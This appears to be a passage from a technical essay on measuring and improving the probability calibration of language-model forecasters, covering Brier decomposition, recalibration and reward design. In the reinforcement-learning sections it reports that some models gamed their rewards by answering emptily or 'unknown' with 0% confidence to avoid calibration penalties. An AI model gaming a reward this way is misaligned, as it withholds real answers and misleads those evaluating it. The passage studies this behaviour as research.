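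The models' accuracy again depended heavily on the question. On 76 of the 287 questions, their average Brier score was worse than 0.25 both with and without research. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. These results don't show whether the models or the market forecast better, because a 2.7-point lead is only about 0.02 on the Brier score, and 54 questions are too few to confirm a gap of that size.

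### One model in several versions

Some studies keep the underlying model fixed and change how it is trained or used. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B five times, each time with a different strictly proper score as the reward. They tested the resulting models on 965 news questions with a base rate of 28.5%. Forecasting that base rate for every question would give a Brier score of 0.204.

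They broke down the improvement using a method that one of them, Ville Satopää, had developed with other colleagues for human forecasters. It assumes that a normally distributed signal underlies each forecast. Bias is how far the signal leans towards "yes" or "no" overall, information is the part of its variation that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the rest. The last three columns show how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score.

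| Trained on | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Reducing bias contributed the most for all five rewards, though only narrowly for one of them. The two versions in the table reached the same Brier score, one with steadier forecasts and the other with better-informed ones.

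Differences this small can come from variation between training runs. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both versions three times, the Brier scores ranged from 0.164 to 0.167 for the logarithmic reward and from 0.164 to 0.168 for the Brier reward. ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic reward alone, so one run isn't enough to tell which reward gives better calibration. Average AUROC was identical. The difference in information and noise persisted, which is compatible with equal AUROCs because extra information improves the ranking of events and extra noise worsens it. But separating information from noise requires assuming that the signal is normally distributed.

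In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five ways of coordinating several copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They predicted how each would affect reliability and resolution, then tested the predictions on 100 Polymarket questions. Three of the five predictions were correct, but no difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

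The sample was too small by their own calculation. In *Foresight Arena*, a paper from the same spring, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to detect a lead of 0.02 over the market with 80% probability. The decompositions in that paper are of simulated agents, so they aren't evidence about real models. The components of a score are even harder to measure than the total. On 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins, chance adds about 0.015 to the reliability term, which is more than the 0.012 that Li and colleagues measured for Opus on 1,500 questions.

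## Did a prompt or fine-tune improve calibration, or only move the average forecast?

Suppose a model forecasts a set of events with a base rate of 35%. It assigns a probability of 30% to half of them, of which 20% happen, and 60% to the other half, of which 50% happen. Both forecasts are ten percentage points too high. The model's reliability is 0.01, its resolution is 0.0225 and its Brier score is 0.215. A developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), which lowers the two probabilities to 20% and 50%. Reliability falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.205. Resolution is still 0.0225, because the model sorts the events into the same two groups.

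On a second set of questions, the events in these two groups happen 35% and 65% of the time. The original forecasts of 30% and 60% are five points too low and score 0.23. The fine-tuned forecasts are fifteen points too low and score 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time. Fine-tuning just lowered the forecasts by ten points, which helps only where events are rarer than the original forecasts implied.

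### Recalibrating both versions

A simple control is to give both versions the best available shift before comparing them. It works in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that no corrected forecast can leave the range from 0 to 1:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The shift $\alpha$ moves all forecasts up or down. A slope $\beta$ above 1 makes them more extreme, and a slope below 1 makes them more cautious. This two-parameter recalibration is called Platt scaling. The analyst fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each version on one half of the questions, scores the corrected forecasts on the other half, and then swaps the halves.

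For the original model above, correcting with $\alpha=-0.45$ and $\beta=1.11$ changes forecasts of 30% and 60% to 20% and 50%. The fine-tuned version needs no correction. Both then have a Brier score of 0.205, so the apparent improvement disappears. The table adds a different fine-tune with the same raw Brier score.

| Version | Stated | Observed | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | After recalibration |
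|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30%, 60% | 20%, 50% | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.215 | 0.205 |
| Ten points lower | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Better informed | 30%, 80% | 10%, 60% | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.205 | 0.165 |

Recalibration shows that the better-informed version is the only one of the three whose forecasts distinguish between the events. But it is also the worst calibrated, so an analyst who looked only at ECE would reject it.

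Applying the correction in two steps helps show what the training changed. If a version's lead disappears once each version has its best shift, with $\beta$ fixed at 1, the training moved the average forecast. If the lead disappears only once each has its best slope too, the training changed how extreme the forecasts are. A lead that remains after both steps usually means better information, although it can also come from a bend in the calibration curve that two parameters can't correct. Errors in the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add a little to each version's Brier score, but most of that cancels in the comparison.

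The control can reverse a published result. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 questions from research notes, then forecast them again with extra notes on three to five subquestions for each. They are among the few to publish the components:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
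|---|---|---|---|
| Without subquestions | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| With subquestions | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.132 |

The subquestions improved calibration but slightly reduced resolution, even though the extra research was done two days later and could use newer information. With perfect recalibration, the version without subquestions would score about 0.115 and the version with them about 0.124, so the simpler method would do better (lower is better). The models in this study also had average forecasts between 37% and 42%, while 29.2% of the questions resolved "yes", so simply lowering all the forecasts could have improved calibration.

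None of these differences is well established. The subquestions came out ahead in 94.4% of bootstrap samples, which falls short of the usual standard, and the drop in resolution is smaller than the difference in Brier scores. The same model with the same kind of research had a reliability of 0.013 on all 1,499 questions, half the baseline figure for this random third of them, so part of the improvement may have arisen because the baseline was poor by chance.

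### Testing where the base rate is different

Recalibration forgives any lean in the forecasts, which is too generous if the eventual user has no past outcomes to fit a correction on. That user needs to know whether the improvement holds up on other questions. In the example, these are the Brier scores on the two sets:

| | Base rate 35% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.230 |
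| Ten points lower | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| Always the set's own base rate | 0.2275 | 0.250 |
| Always 35% | 0.2275 | 0.2725 |

The last row is a forecast that always equals the first set's base rate. It is a fairer baseline for a fine-tuned model than the second set's own base rate, because a model can learn the training base rate in advance. But beating this baseline on the second set isn't enough to show skill. The version with the ten-point cut beats it and still has no skill relative to the second set's actual base rate.

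Testing on several forecasting benchmarks may not help much in telling better calibration from a shift in the average forecast, because the benchmarks often have similar base rates. The share of "yes" answers was 28.5% in the news questions that Turtel and colleagues used and 29.2% in those of Bosse and colleagues, who put Metaculus's share at about 30%. A model that has only learned to lean towards "no" would look better on all three.

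Negating the questions gives a second base rate without any new events. If the original model is consistent, it states 70% and 40% that the events will *not* happen, and the true frequencies are 80% and 50%. Its Brier score is 0.215 again. A fine-tuned version that subtracts ten points from whatever it would have said now states 60% and 30%, and scores 0.245. But if the fine-tuning taught the model that such events are rarer than it had thought, it will state 80% and 50% and keep its score of 0.205. Negation therefore separates a habit of giving low numbers from a belief about the world. (Discarding questions according to their outcomes would also change the base rate, but then even a calibrated model would need corrected odds.)

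A belief of that kind can be useful. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution has announced a plan, questions on whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve "no". A model that learns this will lower its forecasts on those questions and leave its other forecasts unchanged. Applying one shift to all the original forecasts could not reproduce that change, so the gain would remain after recalibration.

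A finer version of the base-rate forecaster can test for this. Kevin Murphy built a baseline for ForecastBench without a language model. It uses the market price on market questions and the historical frequency for that source and type of question on dataset questions. Its Brier Index was 69.9. Of four AI systems, only Murphy's own, BLF, beat it significantly overall, by 3.4 points. On the dataset questions, where the baseline uses only base rates, BLF led by 4.5 points, and Grok 4.20 led by 4.7 in the one round it entered. Cassi's lead of 1.3 points could easily be chance, and Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

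### Prompts that mention base rates

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of prompts. It compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions from ForecastBench. Two of the prompts were about base rates: one told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the specific case, and the other asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

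Two prompts improved the Brier score by 0.011 and 0.014. Of the other prompts, two matched the 0.011 improvement and none exceeded it. Neither of the first two improvements was significant in the main analysis, where the p-value was 0.77 after correction for 37 comparisons. A simpler analysis found both significant, but it treated about 390 forecasts on 100 questions as independent.

The two prompts also produced the lowest average forecasts, 42.8% and 42.7%, compared with 45.3% for the plain request. Lowering every forecast by 2.6 points improves the Brier score by $0.026\times(0.88-2b)$, where $b$ is the base rate. If 30% of the events happened, this improvement is about 0.007, which is half of the larger improvement, and if 20% happened, it is about 0.012.

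The other prompts follow the same pattern. Across all 37, the average forecast and the change in Brier score have a correlation of 0.66, so prompts that led to lower forecasts tended to score better. The correlation hardly changes without the two prompts that did significant harm. One of those told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, updating a starting probability with evidence, and worsened the score by 0.030. The lower averages may have caused the better scores, but a prompt that helps a model recognize non-events will also lower its average. Brier scores from one set of questions, without a decomposition, can't separate these two explanations.

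But a lower average forecast isn't enough by itself. In a second study with two more models and the same 100 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two base-rate prompts. The average forecast fell to 38.4%, but the score improved by only 0.004, which was not significant. The forecasts also varied more than those from the plain request in the first study, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points rather than 18.5. Extra variation worsens the score unless it follows the outcomes.

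Some prompts supply the base rate instead of asking the model to think of one. In OptimismBench, models simply repeated a base rate that the scenario stated. Murphy found that adding historical frequencies to BLF's prompt had a negligible effect, and attributes this to the system finding better data through its own searches. A base rate in the prompt probably helps most when the model has little other information.

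### Rewarding calibration during training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its outputs a numerical reward. Many reasoning models get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence $c$ from that reward. With $y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

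$$y-(c-y)^2.$$

A model that reports its true probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence in it.

The correctness term is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the model only for low squared error, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy, Brier score and ECE were all zero. Applying the same reward only to the text after the answer left the answers intact. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The fourth column gives the Brier score the model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

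| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 | 0.50 |
| Then calibration only, after the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.236 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and calibration together | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is nearly equal in all three rows, so it can't explain the differences. The second model's ECE is less than a quarter of the first one's, but its Brier score is no better than a constant forecast's and its AUROC is close to chance. Training mostly lowered its confidence on everything. The third model's AUROC shows that its confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the constant forecast alone would have achieved more than four fifths of the third model's improvement in Brier score over the first.

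The benefit varies by model. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B, the combined reward lowered the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.24, which is again no better than a constant forecast. AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58.

They also tested the Qwen model on six sets of questions that it had not trained on, with accuracies from 12% to 91%. This amounts to a test across base rates. Averaged over the six, ECE was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with correctness only, and AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.50. The single sets show where the improvement stops:

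| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, untrained model | ECE, correctness only | ECE, combined reward | AUROC, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

(The accuracies are those of the model trained with the combined reward.)

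The model's ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA has to come mainly from overconfidence, because its accuracy of 12% leaves little room for underconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 91%, the ECE of 0.30 has to come mainly from underconfidence for the same reason. If all the error on each dataset was in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, 66% on GSM8K and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between SimpleQA, the hardest set, and CommonsenseQA, the easiest, while average confidence differed by perhaps 15. The training questions came from a harder variant of HotpotQA, on which the model was right 44% of the time after training.

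On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness had an ECE of just 0.09. Damani and colleagues call this deceptive because the model's confidence is between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and about 90% happens to be right for CommonsenseQA. Training with the combined reward made calibration worse there but ranking much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50. A shift and slope fitted to a few hundred CommonsenseQA answers would probably correct most of the error in that model's average confidence, but no such adjustment could improve the ranking of the model trained only for correctness.

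The same team also tried changing only the prompt, which lowered ECE far less than changing the reward did, at least for this model. When they asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### How the reward sets the average confidence

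*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the two parts of the reward, correctness and squared error, are out of proportion. If the squared error counts double, a model that reports its true probability $p$ of being correct gets an average reward of $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, so on hard questions the model does better by giving up than by trying.

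Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer "unknown" with 0% confidence. On the variant of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% when it was rewarded only for correctness. On a set of mathematics problems, it answered "unknown" almost every time. Someone who looked only at calibration would have counted this as progress, because answering "unknown" with 0% confidence is never miscalibrated.

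Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that avoid this trap but punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. In theory, a model maximizes its expected reward under any of them by reporting its honest confidence, but training is imperfect, and the models leaned towards whichever error was punished less. Rewards that punished overconfidence less produced more confident models, mostly at similar accuracy. This pattern appeared with three small models, except in one case with many badly formatted answers. The choice of reward can therefore change the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Testing whether it also changes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires AUROC or a comparison after recalibration.

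### Fine-tuning on questions that have resolved

In forecasting, the reward can be based on event outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score of each forecast as the reward. This reward doesn't need a correctness term because the model can't make an event easier to predict by answering badly.

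A model can fail to answer some questions, and its score then depends on the penalty for missing forecasts. The paper describes a strict scheme, which counts a missing forecast as a squared error of 1, and a soft one, which counts it as 0.25, the score for saying 50%. Suppose a model averages 0.20 on the questions it answers but leaves out a tenth of them. Its strict score is 0.28 and its soft score is 0.205. Fine-tuning that taught it only to finish its answers in the right format could lower the strict score to 0.20 without improving any forecast.

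Murphy encountered this problem with Kimi K2.5, which submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of market questions with an ordinary research loop, but on 82.4% when it kept a running summary of its beliefs. Failed runs without the summary counted as forecasts of 50%. The summary appeared to bring large gains, but Murphy left them out of the results because they mixed better forecasting with fewer failures.

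*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports using a Brier reward to train a small Qwen model that did its own web searches, on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Training changed how the model worked, since searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Calibration also improved by 30–40%, but a shift in the average forecast alone could produce an improvement of that size. On 265 questions, the trained model had a "soft-Brier" score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256. Confirming a gap of 0.002 would take about 10,000 questions if the two models' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points. If soft-Brier is calculated like the usual Brier score, both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

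A larger test set doesn't settle the question either if it resembles the training set. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes fine-tuning on 9,800 Polymarket questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and testing on 2,300 that resolved in the following weeks. This split keeps the test outcomes out of the training data, and 2,300 questions are enough to detect fairly small gaps. But both sets come from the same site within a few months, so a model that had only learned how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes" would probably apply that rate to the test questions.

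The method has another weakness if it ranks a model's forecasts by how close they came to the outcome. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% in seven cases out of ten. The training data will then favour the 90% forecast, although the 70% forecast has the better average Brier score.

The study by Turtel and colleagues is still the best evidence on what such training changes. Reduced bias was the largest source of improvement for all five rewards. Simply shifting the original model's forecasts would probably have produced much of that improvement.

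### Statistical corrections after the fact

Some developers correct a model's output without changing the model. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that averages ten forecasts and then multiplies the average's log-odds by $\sqrt3$. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. They argue that the adjustment is needed because language models give forecasts too close to 50%. They took $\sqrt3$ from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to their questions.

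On 498 ForecastBench questions, the results were:

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Log-odds times $\sqrt3$ | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another set of questions | 0.1134 |

Even without a decomposition, we can tell that all of the gain Alur and colleagues found comes from better calibration. Multiplying log-odds by a positive number keeps the forecasts in the same order and never merges two different ones, so resolution and AUROC don't change. When they fitted the methods on other questions, about half of the gain remained with Platt scaling and almost none with isotonic regression, which has more freedom to fit the peculiarities of one set.

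Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, better than the system's uncorrected average but worse than its corrected one. To make the comparison fair, Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. Their system stayed ahead over a wide range of multipliers, including 1.72, the one that worked best for the superforecasters. However, the original gap of 0.0034 was not significant (p = 0.15).

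A multiplier also moves the average. If most forecasts are below 50%, making them more extreme lowers the mean, which is rewarded wherever "no" is the usual outcome. A multiplier is also the wrong fix for a model whose forecasts are all too high. For the model at the start of this section, multiplying the log odds by $\sqrt3$ turns 30% and 60% into 19% and 67%. The first is now nearly right, but the second is 17 points too high, and reliability worsens from 0.010 to 0.014. Language models also don't always hedge. In the FreeCiv simulations of Lee and colleagues, forecasts already varied too much for the little information they contained, so the multiplier should have been below 1.

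The benefit of Platt scaling also depends on the model. Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.5, preliminary tests showed Brier Index gains of 0.7 points when the model was given the market price and 1.5 when it was not. Allowing a separate shift for each source of questions raised these gains to 1.0 and 1.8. Separate shifts can correct for differences in base rate between sources, which a single shift can't do.

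The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a correction that uses the text of the question as well as the forecast, and reports that it outperformed fine-tuning a model for forecasting. Unlike Platt scaling, this correction can improve resolution, for instance by learning which kinds of question rarely resolve "yes". Its success is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of the underlying model. To measure how much of the gain comes from base rates, one could compare the corrected forecasts with a baseline that, like Murphy's, always forecasts the frequency of "yes" for each kind of question.
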